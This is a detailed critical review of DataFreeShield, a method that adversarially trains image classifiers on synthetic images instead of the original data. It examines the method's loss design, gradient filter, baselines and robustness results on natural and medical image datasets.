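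They are still only two numbers per channel, averaged over all the classes, so they don't record which features occurred together in one image. Since the loss compares whole batches, no single synthetic image has to be typical.

The smoothness loss adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \sum_{i,j} \|\hat{x}_{i,j+1}-\hat{x}_{i,j}\|_2^2 + \|\hat{x}_{i+1,j}-\hat{x}_{i,j}\|_2^2$$

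This loss suppresses speckled patterns that might satisfy the other two. It is based on the general assumption that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and it recovers nothing from the private data.

Yin and colleagues measured the contribution of each loss by training a new ResNet-18 to imitate a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.42% clean accuracy, using only synthetic images. The student reached 13.61% on images made with the class loss alone, little better than guessing, and 29.98% when they added a smoothness penalty and a limit on pixel size. Adding the classifier's stored batch-normalisation statistics raised it to 91.43%. Of the information a classifier keeps about its training data, these statistics are therefore by far the most useful for clean accuracy, but a classifier without batch-normalisation layers does not have them.

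A hospital would want to know whether such images reveal anything about its patients. Lee and colleagues believe the images do not invade privacy because they are "not very human-recognizable", though they acknowledge that an attacker might compare a real image with the synthetic ones to guess whether it was in the training set. Their reassurance is less convincing because the same paper describes readable house numbers in the SVHN images and recognisable dogs, aeroplanes and frogs in those from larger CIFAR-10 classifiers. However, anyone who has the weights can run the same synthesis, so the exposure begins when the owner publishes the network.

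*When Model Knowledge meets Diffusion Model* attributes the remaining gap between synthetic and real images to a lack of prior knowledge about natural images. Its text-to-image model supplies far more of that knowledge than a smoothness penalty can. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses a similar generator, also trained on other real images, for a different defence. This defence removes noise from each incoming image before classifying it and has provable guarantees. The paper also adapts the generator to the task with a few synthetic reference images.

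### Random loss weights

The three losses pull the pixels in different directions, and their weights decide the compromise. Earlier methods fix the weights once. Lee and colleagues draw new ones for every batch:

$$L_{\text{synth}} = \alpha_1 L_{\text{class}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{feature}} + \alpha_3 L_{\text{prior}}, \qquad \alpha_i \sim U(0,1)$$

Each batch's α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and stays fixed while that batch is optimised. The 60,000 images generated for CIFAR-10 therefore use 300 values of α, and the 10,000 generated for each medical dataset use 50.

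With fixed weights, every batch covers much the same region of feature space. Lee and colleagues plotted the features of synthetic CIFAR-10 images and found that a high class weight made the classes distinct but packed the images tightly around the class centres. With the class weight at zero, the images lost the class information that a classifier needs. Random weights produce batches of both kinds and many in between. This variety should help because adversarial training affects the classifier only near the training images, so a tightly packed set leaves most of the space around real images unaffected.

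They illustrated the effect with points in a plane. They trained a four-layer network with batch normalisation to classify the points, then generated equal numbers of synthetic points using fixed weights and using random weights. The fixed weights produced tight clusters that mostly followed the classes but covered little of the area occupied by the real points. The random weights spread the points much more widely, closer to the real distribution. Both sets contained stray points that didn't fit their artificial labels. The example is helpful, but spreading points over a plane is far easier than covering the space of CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each.

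When Yin and colleagues searched for good fixed weights on CIFAR-10, their best weights for the feature loss were at least 40,000 times as large as the one for smoothness. Oddly, Lee and colleagues draw both weights from the same range. Unless their code rescales the losses first, most draws must be very far from the balance that worked best for Yin and colleagues, and some of the extra variety may come from much smoother images.

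### A training loss without artificial labels

The second stage starts with *S*, a copy of the original classifier *T*. For each synthetic image *x̂*, PGD-10 produces an attacked version *x̂′*, and training minimises

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(S(\hat{x}),T(\hat{x})\big) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(\hat{x}'),T(\hat{x})\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(\hat{x}'),S(\hat{x})\big)$$

The first term keeps the copy's output on the clean image close to the original classifier's, which protects clean accuracy. The second term, which Lee and colleagues also used with public images, matches the copy's output on the attacked image to the original classifier's output on the clean image. The third keeps the copy's outputs on the clean and attacked images close together, so that a small change in the image changes the answer little.

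At the start of training, *S* and *T* are identical, so the first term is zero and the second and third are equal. Those two diverge as training changes *S*. A constant predictor would minimize the third term alone, but the first two prevent *S* from becoming one by tying its answers to those of *T*, the original classifier.

None of the terms contains the artificial label. Standard adversarial training treats the label as correct, which makes sense for a photograph that a person has labelled. A synthetic image's label is only the target it was optimised towards, and the image may not match it. In their conference slides, Lee and colleagues give the example of an image labelled "cat" that a person would call a rabbit. Random weights probably make such mismatches more common, since a batch with a class weight near zero hardly moves towards its labels.

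The original classifier's output at least describes how that classifier responds to the finished image. Suppose it gives an image labelled "cat" a 55% probability of being a cat and a 40% probability of being a dog. Training on the hard label would push the copy towards 100% cat, whereas the loss above trains it to reproduce the 55% and the 40%.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *It's All In the Teacher*, had already found signs of a conflict between the two kinds of target. They studied quantisation, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits, and compared the gradients of the hard-label and teacher-matching losses. The gradients pointed in similar directions on real CIFAR-10 images, but on synthetic images they pointed in partly opposite directions throughout training, so a step that improved one loss tended to worsen the other. However, the student had low-precision weights only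 in the synthetic run, which confounds the comparison. Choi and colleagues suggest that a quantised network may lack the capacity to satisfy both losses.

The table shows how the weights λ₁ and λ₂ affect WRN-28-10, the largest network that Lee and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10. The figures are percentages, and robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| λ₁ (match the original classifier under attack) | λ₂ (keep the copy's outputs close) | Clean | Robust |
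|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.48 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 89.47 | 40.46 |
| 0 | 1 | 82.11 | 45.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 86.74 | 43.73 |

Each term gives substantial robustness on its own. The third term alone gives slightly more than the two together, but clean accuracy is 4.6 points lower. Lee and colleagues set both weights to 1 as the best balance.

Lee and colleagues could see that balance only because they had real CIFAR-10 images to test on. Someone with only a private classifier would have to accept their settings without testing them on real data. The settings do seem to work across datasets, since Lee and colleagues used the same two weights for every one.

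### The gradient filter

An ordinary training step averages the gradients of a batch and moves every parameter accordingly. DataFreeShield instead computes separate gradients for *B* batches, either 10 or 20 in the main experiments, and checks for each parameter whether they agree on the direction. If *g*_k^(b) is the gradient of parameter *k* on batch *b*, the agreement score is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathrm{sign}\big(g_k^{(b)}\big)$$

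A score of 1 or −1 means that every batch's gradient has the same sign, and 0 means that the signs are evenly split. If the score's absolute value is below a threshold τ, the parameter doesn't change in that step. Otherwise the update is the sum of only the gradients that have the majority sign.

Suppose there are ten batches and the threshold is 0.5. If eight gradients are positive and two are negative, the score is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, and the update adds up the eight positive gradients. If seven are positive and three are negative, the score is 0.4 and the parameter stays where it is. A threshold of 0.5 therefore requires three quarters of the batches to agree on the sign.

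The size of the gradients does not affect the vote. If eight batches have a gradient of 0.1 and two have −0.3, the plain sum is 0.2, but the filter discards the two negative gradients and the sum becomes 0.8. If seven batches have a gradient of 1 and three have −0.01, the plain sum is almost 7, but the filter makes no update.

The idea comes from work on training across several data sources, or environments. *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning* (2022) describes how Parascandolo and colleagues set a gradient component to zero when its sign was inconsistent across environments, reasoning that a consistent direction is more likely to reflect something the environments share. It also reports that such masks can slow training by blocking too many components, and proposes a milder version. In DataFreeShield, the synthetic batches take the place of the environments. Because each batch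 was made with its own loss weights, a direction shared by most batches is less likely to be an artefact of one mixture of losses.

Lee and colleagues explain the benefit in terms of flat minima. Training searches for parameters with low loss on the training images. The loss on the test images is lowest at slightly different parameters, and the difference is probably larger when the training images are synthetic. If the loss rises steeply around the chosen parameters, even a small difference makes the test loss high.

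Suppose a model has one parameter, and its loss on the training images has a sharp minimum of 0.1 and a flat minimum of 0.5. Near the sharp minimum, the loss rises by ten times the squared distance from it, and near the flat one, by the squared distance. The sharp minimum is better on the training images. But if both minima shift by 0.5 on the test images and the parameter keeps its trained value, the loss becomes 0.1 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.6 at the sharp minimum and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 at the flat one.

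Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) found some evidence for this link in ordinary adversarial training. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, they randomly perturbed the weights of many CIFAR-10 models and measured how much the loss on attacked images rose. Models with smaller rises were generally more robust on test images. But they warn against judging flatness by eye. Some changes to training improved robustness without making the plotted surface look flatter, and one method's surface looked flat in random directions but was very sharp in directions chosen to raise the loss. Lee and colleagues may well be right that their filter works by flattening the surface, but they showed this only with plots along random directions and did not measure flatness.

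On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, robust accuracy was 41.40% without the filter, 43.73% with a threshold of 0.5, and 39.12% when the filter required every batch to agree. Part of the gain may not come from the threshold. Lee and colleagues raise the learning rate in proportion to the number of batches, so the filter also changes the size and frequency of the updates. With 20 batches, a threshold of 0.1 blocks only exact ties, yet accuracy still reached 42.17%. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore seems to add about 1.5 points, a difference that repeated runs might not reproduce.

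The filter's benefit is less certain on SVHN. WRN-28-10 reached 62.66% with the full method. Lee and colleagues report 61.99% at a threshold of zero, but 65.66% in a separate comparison that apparently left the filter out. Depending on which is the right baseline, the filter either raised the result by less than a point or lowered it by three.

### What each part adds

Lee and colleagues added the parts one at a time on CIFAR-10. Their baseline used the same three synthesis losses with fixed weights and trained with TRADES, which combines a hard-label loss on clean images with a penalty for differences between the clean and attacked outputs. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, with clean accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

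| Version | ResNet-20 | ResNet-56 | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, TRADES | 2.03 (86.42) | 24.34 (78.22) | 37.96 (80.29) |
| With the new training loss | 14.61 (82.58) | 27.42 (83.72) | 36.34 (91.46) |
| With random loss weights as well | 19.09 (77.83) | 27.69 (83.67) | 41.40 (88.16) |
| With the gradient filter as well | 22.65 (74.79) | 30.51 (81.30) | 43.73 (86.74) |

The full method gained 20.62 points on ResNet-20, the smallest network, but only 6.17 on ResNet-56 and 5.77 on WRN-28-10. The new loss accounts for most of the gain on ResNet-20. On WRN-28-10 it lowered robust accuracy by 1.62 points but raised clean accuracy by 11. Random weights then added 5.06 points on WRN-28-10 and a negligible 0.27 on ResNet-56.

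Adding the parts in this order doesn't show how much they depend on each other. In another comparison, Lee and colleagues trained with TRADES on images made with random weights. Robust accuracy fell from the values in the table's first row, from 2.03% to 1.75% on ResNet-20, from 24.34% to 9.36% on ResNet-56 and from 37.96% to 37.08% on WRN-28-10. Random weights helped only in combination with the new loss, probably because they produce more images that don't match their artificial labels, which harms TRADES but not the new loss.

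The same comparison suggests why ResNet-20 gained so much. On images made with random weights, its accuracy under PGD-10 was almost the same with TRADES (26.81%) as with the new loss (27.42%), but its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 1.75% to 19.09%. TRADES had produced a network that only looked robust under PGD-10, and the new loss removed most of the gap between the two attacks.

### The cost of generating the images

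On one RTX 3090, a high-end consumer graphics card, generating 10,000 images took 0.7 hours with ResNet-18 at the medical image size. At the CIFAR-10 size, it took 0.6 hours with ResNet-20, 2.6 with ResNet-56 and 3.6 with WRN-28-10. The full 60,000 images would take 3.6 to 21.6 hours on one card. Batches don't depend on one another, so Lee and colleagues split the work among several cards.

Adversarial training then adds 100 epochs, or 200 for ResNet-18 and ResNet-20. By a rough count, making the WRN-28-10 images takes 300 × 2,000 = 600,000 gradient computations on batches of 200, and training on them takes a little over half as many, mostly for the attack. The images only have to be made once for each classifier, since later training runs can reuse them.

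### Baselines from other tasks

No established method existed for this problem, so Lee and colleagues adapted four methods from related problems. All four train an image generator alongside the copy of the classifier, instead of making a fixed dataset first.

DaST comes from research on attacks. As *Back in Black* (2021) explains, it trains a substitute for a model that the attacker can only query, then uses the substitute to design adversarial examples. DFME, from *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), aims to copy someone else's model accurately. AIT is Choi and colleagues' quantisation method. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed DFARD in *Out of Thin Air* to transfer robustness from a large robust model to a small one. *FERD* continues this work, with attention to how robustness differs between classes.

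| Method | What its generator learns to make | What Lee and colleagues changed |
|---|---|---|
| DaST | Images that the copy misclassifies | Trained the copy on attacked images |
| DFME | Images on which the copy and the original disagree | Trained the copy on attacked images |
| AIT | Images that match the artificial label and the stored statistics | Replaced its training loss with TRADES |
| DFARD | Images on which the copy and the original disagree, at a difficulty that adapts to the copy's progress | Replaced the robust teacher with the ordinary classifier |

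These changes probably weakened some of the methods considerably. AIT was distinctive in dropping the hard-label loss and in scaling the gradients so that enough low-precision weights would change. The scaling has no purpose outside quantisation, and TRADES brought back the hard labels that Choi and colleagues had deliberately removed. TRADES also did badly on synthetic images in Lee and colleagues' own tests, at least with the smaller networks. DFARD lost the robust teacher it was designed to learn from, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge greatly reduces its effectiveness. They also had to rebuild DFARD from its published description and choose a generator themselves, because the original code was unavailable.

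DaST and DFME kept nearly all their original settings, which their designers had chosen for copying a model's ordinary behaviour. Several of these runs never converged, and some ended at exactly 10.00% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adapting the methods to a new task may not be the only cause. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reports that even in the original task, the copy's accuracy swings up and down during training, possibly because the generator's images keep changing, and that without real data nobody can tell when to stop. DataFreeShield avoids the changing images by finishing its dataset before training begins.

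The first row of the ablation, a simple combination of Yin and colleagues' style of synthesis with plain TRADES, is therefore a better baseline than the four borrowed methods, at least for the larger networks. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, this combination had 37.96% robust accuracy, while AIT, the best of the borrowed methods, had 9.47%. DataFreeShield leads AIT by 34 points but leads the combination of existing techniques by less than six.

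## How close does data-free training come on natural images?

On CIFAR-10, how close data-free training comes depends mostly on the strength of the attack. With the largest network that Lee and colleagues tested, DataFreeShield recovers 91% of the robust accuracy achieved by training on real data at a budget of 2/255, but only 34% at 8/255, the budget that most published comparisons use. Smaller networks recover less. Even the 34% probably overstates how close data-free training comes, because other researchers have trained considerably more robust models on the same real images.

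### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Lee and colleagues trained models for four budgets, both on the original data and with DataFreeShield. Each cell below gives the real-data model's AutoAttack accuracy, then the data-free model's, both in per cent, with the share recovered in brackets.

| Dataset and network | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 65.53 / 46.73 (71%) | 54.37 / 22.65 (42%) | 45.88 / 11.03 (24%) | 37.30 / 4.71 (13%) |
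| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 67.42 / 55.44 (82%) | 56.54 / 30.51 (54%) | 47.50 / 16.11 (34%) | 39.97 / 7.80 (20%) |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 74.81 / 68.12 (91%) | 62.84 / 43.73 (70%) | 52.23 / 26.07 (50%) | 44.04 / 14.79 (34%) |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 86.72 / 72.17 (83%) | 74.59 / 47.55 (64%) | 60.56 / 31.15 (51%) | 40.31 / 20.84 (52%) |
| SVHN, ResNet-56 | 87.85 / 78.47 (89%) | 79.67 / 57.54 (72%) | 57.95 / 40.88 (71%) | 51.21 / 29.04 (57%) |
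| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 88.16 / 82.93 (94%) | 76.72 / 62.66 (82%) | 57.36 / 45.57 (79%) | 32.94 / 31.77 (96%) |

On CIFAR-10, the share falls with every increase in the budget for all three networks. With WRN-28-10, the gap grows from 7 percentage points at 2/255 to 29 at 8/255. The data-free WRN-28-10 has 43.73% robust accuracy at 4/255, almost the same as the real-data model at 8/255, so it withstands about half as large a perturbation at that accuracy. The data-free ResNet-20 withstands about a third as large a perturbation, since its accuracy at 2/255 roughly matches that of the real-data model at 6/255.

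At 8/255, the WRN-28-10 model trained on real data classifies 76.76% of unaltered photographs correctly and the data-free model 76.63%, so a general loss of accuracy doesn't explain the gap. AutoAttack makes the real-data model misclassify 43% of the photographs it had classified correctly, compared with 81% for the data-free model.

At smaller budgets, the data-free WRN-28-10 has higher clean accuracy than the real-data model, by 91.56% to 86.34% at 2/255 and 86.74% to 82.89% at 4/255. Giving up that extra clean accuracy did not close the gap in robust accuracy at 4/255. Lee and colleagues tried many weights for the terms of their training loss, and one combination lowered clean accuracy to 82.75%, about level with the real-data model, but raised robust accuracy only to 45.16%, against 62.84% with real data. The best weights for ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 likewise raised the share recovered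 by only three to five points, even though they were chosen using test results.

More synthetic images wouldn't help much either. When Lee and colleagues varied the number of images from 10,000 to 100,000, robust accuracy levelled off at around 50,000 to 60,000. ResNet-20 gained little robustness from fewer than 20,000.

Larger networks help data-free training more than real-data training. Replacing ResNet-20 with WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 adds 21 points to the data-free score but only 8 to the real-data score. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger classifiers yield better synthetic images because they learn better representations, and that small networks are harder to train robustly in any case. Their experiments don't separate the two effects, because each network both supplies the images and is trained on them. Training ResNet-20 on images made from WRN-28-10 would help, but they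 don't report doing this.

### The constant predictor again

Data-free training recovers a larger share of real-data accuracy on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 for every network and budget, partly because a constant predictor already scores 19.59% on SVHN and only 10% on CIFAR-10. At 4/255, SVHN still leads when only accuracy above these levels is counted. WRN-28-10 then recovers 75% on SVHN and 64% on CIFAR-10, down from 82% and 70% without the adjustment, and ResNet-20 recovers 51% and 29%.

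At 8/255 the correction matters much more. The data-free ResNet-20 and ResNet-56 have robust accuracies of 4.71% and 7.80% on CIFAR-10, which is worse than a constant predictor. Their clean accuracies are 63.69% and 73.05%, but an attacker at this budget can make them misclassify nearly every image. On SVHN, ResNet-20 is barely above the constant predictor. The share for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 drops from 34% to 14%.

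On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two of the borrowed methods had higher robust accuracy than DataFreeShield in runs where training failed, though neither resulting network would be useful. An AIT run with ResNet-56 never converged and ended with 10.06% clean and 9.96% robust accuracy, compared with 7.80% robust accuracy for DataFreeShield. A failed DaST run with ResNet-20 had 6.81% robust accuracy, compared with DataFreeShield's 4.71%.

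At 2/255, by contrast, the borrowed methods sometimes work. AIT reached 66.23% on SVHN with ResNet-56, which is 75% of the real-data figure, but only 10.92% at 8/255. So coming close to the real-data figure at a small budget is weak evidence that a method will do so at a larger one.

### How good is the real-data baseline?

The near tie on SVHN at 8/255, 32.94% with real data and 31.77% without, is weak evidence that data-free training comes close, because the real-data model is probably unsound. Its accuracy under PGD-10 is 68.35%, more than 35 points above its accuracy under AutoAttack. For the same network trained on real CIFAR-10 data at the same budget, that gap is less than 4 points.

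The ranking of the SVHN networks trained on real data is also odd. Under PGD-10, WRN-28-10 is the most robust of the three, as expected of the largest network. Under AutoAttack it is the least robust, behind ResNet-20 at 40.31% and ResNet-56 at 51.21%. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, so the tie between the real-data and data-free WRN-28-10 more likely reflects a poor real-data run than an unusually good data-free one. If ResNet-56's real-data score is used as the baseline instead, the share recovered by the data-free WRN-28-10 falls from 96% to 62%, and a properly trained real-data WRN-28-10 might lower it further.

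The SVHN results seem to become unreliable at 6/255. There, the smallest network has the highest real-data AutoAttack score, and WRN-28-10's score is almost 18 points below its PGD-10 accuracy. The SVHN shares at 6/255 and 8/255 are therefore likely to be too high. Those at 2/255 and 4/255 look more reliable, since accuracy is nearly the same under both attacks.

At 4/255, the real-data ResNet-56 has higher accuracy under AutoAttack (79.67%) than under PGD-10 (79.53%), although AutoAttack should be the stronger test. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the table lists the same 79.53% under PGD-10 for WRN-28-10, so one of the entries may be a copying error. Three SVHN entries for the borrowed methods show the same reversal. In the worst of them, DFARD has 15.94% under PGD-10 and 19.68% under AutoAttack, while the paper's main table gives 18.65% and 0.19% for the same method, network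 and budget. DataFreeShield's scores at 4/255 agree between the two tables.

On CIFAR-10, the real-data models show no sign of masking, but they are weak for their size. Lee and colleagues obtained 44.04% with WRN-28-10, whereas *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% at 8/255 for ordinary PGD-10 training of the smaller PreActResNet-18. The second figure is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.54, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

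Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, trained WRN-28-10 on only the original CIFAR-10 images with eight methods, including their own. Robust accuracy ranged from 50.67% to 54.56%. They started with a learning rate of 0.1, while Lee and colleagues list a rate of 0.0001 for adversarial training. If Lee and colleagues also used that rate for their real-data runs, the weights may have changed too little from those of the ordinary classifier for the networks to become as robust as they could.

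DM-AT, a 2023 recipe that adds images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's own training set, gives a still higher reference of 67.31%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* raises this to 67.86% with an additional training signal from inside the diffusion model. The next table compares DataFreeShield's 14.79% with each reference.

| Reference for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy (%) | Share recovered by DataFreeShield (%) |
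|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, original data | 44.04 | 34 |
| Luo and colleagues, weakest of eight methods | 50.67 | 29 |
| Luo and colleagues, strongest of eight methods | 54.56 | 27 |
| DM-AT, 1 million generated images | 63.35 | 23 |
| DM-AT, 20 million generated images | 67.31 | 22 |

The 34% figure is better for judging how much worse synthetic images are than real ones, because it comes closest to keeping the rest of the training the same. For someone deciding whether to withhold a dataset, 22% is the better estimate because the relevant comparison is with the best training that dataset could have supported. Some of DM-AT's advantage comes from very long training, up to 2,400 passes through the data, which might also help a data-free method.

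DM-AT's 20-million-image model has 88.38% accuracy at 2/255, even though it was trained on attacks of 8/255. The best data-free result, DataFreeShield's 68.12%, is 77% of that, rather than 91%. The DM-AT model also has slightly higher clean accuracy, at 92.44% against 91.56%, so here the data-free model has no advantage to offset its lower robustness.

### Two missing baselines

Lee and colleagues report data-free results for CIFAR-100 at 4/255, but their tables contain no real-data results. DataFreeShield reached 5.97% robust accuracy and 41.67% clean accuracy with ResNet-20, 9.49% and 39.29% with ResNet-56, and 16.44% and 61.35% with WRN-28-10. The borrowed methods reached at most 2.04% robust accuracy.

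Results at a larger budget can still set an upper limit on the share recovered. An attacker who may change pixel values by up to 8/255 can also make every change allowed at 4/255, so a model's robust accuracy can't be lower at 4/255 than at 8/255. The eight WRN-28-10 models that Luo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 images scored between 27.04% and 31.24% at 8/255. DataFreeShield scored 16.44% at 4/255, so it recovered at most 61% of the robust accuracy of the weakest of these models and 53% of that of the strongest. On CIFAR-10, the share at 4/255 was 70% against the baseline of Lee and colleagues, so data-free training seems to fall further behind when there are more classes, although the two comparisons use different real-data baselines.

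The second gap concerns attacks measured by ℓ2 distance, for which Lee and colleagues again give no real-data results. They set the limit at 128/255, or about 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. DataFreeShield with WRN-28-10 reached 42.09% on CIFAR-10, 56.94% on SVHN and 17.14% on CIFAR-100, close to its results at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* provides a rough comparison for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. A slightly deeper network, WRN-34-10, had 62.28% robust accuracy after training on the original images alone, and WRN-28-10 had 70.25% after DM-AT training with 20 million generated images. DataFreeShield's robust accuracy is 68% of the first figure and 60% of the second. Both comparison models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and models trained against ℓ2 attacks would probably score higher.

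### Could gradient masking inflate the data-free scores?

The choice of attack greatly affects how close data-free training appears. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the data-free WRN-28-10 has 27.61% accuracy under PGD-10 and 14.79% under AutoAttack. The real-data model drops much less, from 47.88% to 44.04%. The data-free model therefore recovers 58% of the real-data model's accuracy under PGD-10, but 34% under AutoAttack.

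AutoAttack might miss some adversarial examples, so Lee and colleagues ran further attacks on their 4/255 models. The table gives the remaining accuracy (%) of the data-free WRN-28-10.

| Attack | How it works | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unaltered images | 86.74 | 94.14 |
| GenAttack | Evolves a population of altered images without gradients | 85.15 | 93.44 |
| Boundary attack | Starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original | 86.66 | 91.77 |
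| SPSA | Estimates gradients by trying random changes | 55.12 | 70.01 |
| PGD, 1 step | Follows the gradient once | 80.16 | 90.74 |
| PGD, 10 steps | Follows the gradient repeatedly | 51.13 | 69.60 |
| PGD, 100 steps | The same with a longer search | 50.32 | 68.76 |
| AutoAttack | Combines four attacks | 43.73 | 62.66 |
| A3 | Adapts its search to the model | 43.66 | 62.97 |
| Automated | Searches for an attack suited to the model | 43.72 | 62.75 |
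| PGD, 1,000 steps, no limit | May change the image without restriction | 0.00 | 0.00 |

There are none of the usual signs of gradient masking. Gradient attacks succeed more often than gradient-free ones, attacks with more steps succeed more often than those with fewer, and attacks with no limit on perturbation size always succeed. The adaptive attacks, which were the strongest test of the AutoAttack scores, lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points across all three networks and both datasets.

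The gradient-free results are limited evidence of robustness. The boundary attack changed the outcome for fewer than one CIFAR-10 image in a thousand, and an attack that weak would probably miss most hidden adversarial examples. SPSA and the Square Attack within AutoAttack are better checks.

Lee and colleagues also tested attacks designed to exploit their own training method. They replaced PGD's cross-entropy loss with parts of their training loss, and separately attacked the network's internal features with a larger budget of 10/255. The most successful attack reduced the CIFAR-10 WRN-28-10's accuracy to 51.21%, no lower than ordinary PGD-10 did.

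These checks make the data-free scores at 4/255 fairly credible. But Lee and colleagues describe no similar checks on the real-data models or at 8/255, where PGD-10 and AutoAttack disagree more. The checks would have been most useful for the SVHN model with the 35-point discrepancy. If stronger attacks lowered the data-free scores at 8/255, the first table's shares for 8/255 would be too high even if the baseline were accurate.

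### Later methods and larger images

A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no method that improves on DataFreeShield under the same conditions, which are starting from an ordinary classifier and using no other images or pretrained generator. It also found no independent replication of DataFreeShield. The search was not exhaustive, so either may exist.

The nearest later work, *FERD*, starts from a teacher that is already robust. On CIFAR-10 with MobileNet-V2, a small network, it reports a 6.4% improvement in AutoAttack accuracy on the worst class over other ways of copying a robust teacher. This is little evidence of how well robustness can be created from an ordinary teacher. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* doesn't meet the conditions either, because it relies on a pretrained generator.

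Lee and colleagues report no results on ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger and fall into 1,000 classes. Training on real data already sets a high standard there. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports that adversarial training on the original images gives two modern architectures, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16, robust accuracies of 49.40% and 51.62% at 4/255. Four million generated images and the additional training signal raise these to 56.42% and 55.53%.

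A data-free method would face several difficulties at that scale. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, each synthetic image has 150,528 values to optimise, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image. The larger number of classes may also matter, since DataFreeShield's robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 43.73% on CIFAR-10 to 16.44% on CIFAR-100, where the images are the same size. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 also normally have no batch-normalisation layers, so they lack the stored statistics that DataFreeShield uses to synthesise images.

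## How close does it come on medical images?

On medical images, DataFreeShield recovers 25% to 98% of the robust accuracy that training on the original data gives. The highest shares mean little, because on those datasets a model that gave the same answer for every image would do about as well. On the five other datasets with a real-data baseline, the share averages 47%, which is higher than on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, although the two sets of experiments differ in several other ways.

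### Results on seven subsets

Lee and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on seven MedMNIST subsets with a perturbation budget of 8/255, once on the original images and once on 10,000 synthetic images made from the classifier. Each cell below gives the real-data model's accuracy followed by the data-free model's, in per cent. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, with the share that the data-free model recovers in brackets.

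| Subset | Clean, ResNet-18 | Robust, ResNet-18 | Clean, ResNet-50 | Robust, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derma | 66.90 / 66.98 | 63.01 / 61.85 (98%) | 67.58 / 67.78 | 60.14 / 58.05 (97%) |
| Tissue | 50.33 / 32.07 | 34.25 / 31.57 (92%) | 48.94 / 31.91 | 35.06 / 26.68 (76%) |
| OrganC | 91.13 / 83.35 | 80.55 / 42.56 (53%) | 90.52 / 86.56 | 80.94 / 59.86 (74%) |
| OrganA | 92.79 / 86.44 | 80.75 / 44.90 (56%) | 92.67 / 90.80 | 82.25 / 37.42 (45%) |
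| OrganS | 79.01 / 64.43 | 61.95 / 24.31 (39%) | 79.08 / 66.61 | 64.57 / 33.63 (52%) |
| Path | 74.37 / 33.06 | 49.35 / 25.38 (51%) | 72.62 / 41.63 | 48.68 / 12.28 (25%) |
| Blood | 86.73 / 59.89 | 70.36 / 19.29 (27%) | 85.41 / 74.63 | 70.51 / 30.17 (43%) |

The share recovered does not account for the loss of clean accuracy, which is severe on some subsets. On Path, the original ResNet-18 classifier labels 92.19% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarial training on real data lowers this to 74.37%, and data-free training lowers it to 33.06%. The loss is much smaller on the Organ subsets.

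Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the original classifier has clean accuracy *A*₀ and gets every attacked image wrong, while its replacement has clean accuracy *A*₁ and robust accuracy *R*₁. If all errors are equally bad, the replacement makes fewer of them once the fraction of attacked images exceeds

$$q = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{(A_0 - A_1) + R_1}$$

For Path with ResNet-18, *q* is 70% for the data-free model and 27% for the real-data one. Few hospitals could expect attackers to alter most of their slides. For OrganC with ResNet-50, *q* is about 7% for the data-free model, or a little more if the original classifier survives some attacks. So the two data-free models differ greatly in practical value, even though their shares are similar (51% on Path and 53% on OrganC).

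The choice of network also matters more without real data. The robust accuracy of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 differs by at most three percentage points when they are trained on real data, but by 17 points on OrganC, 13 on Path and 11 on Blood when they are trained without it. Neither data-free network is consistently better on medical images, whereas the larger networks always did better on natural images. Without real test images, there would be no way to tell which medical networks were robust.

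Some of this variation may be chance. Lee and colleagues also list ResNet-18 results for four of the same subsets in a separate test of modified attacks, and the figures don't all match. Clean accuracy in the separate test is 49.34% instead of 59.89% on Blood, and 76.89% instead of 83.35% on OrganC. Robust accuracy differs less, at 18.77% instead of 19.29% on Blood and 45.18% instead of 42.56% on OrganC. They don't explain the discrepancy. If the results come from separate training runs, clean accuracy can change by ten points between runs.

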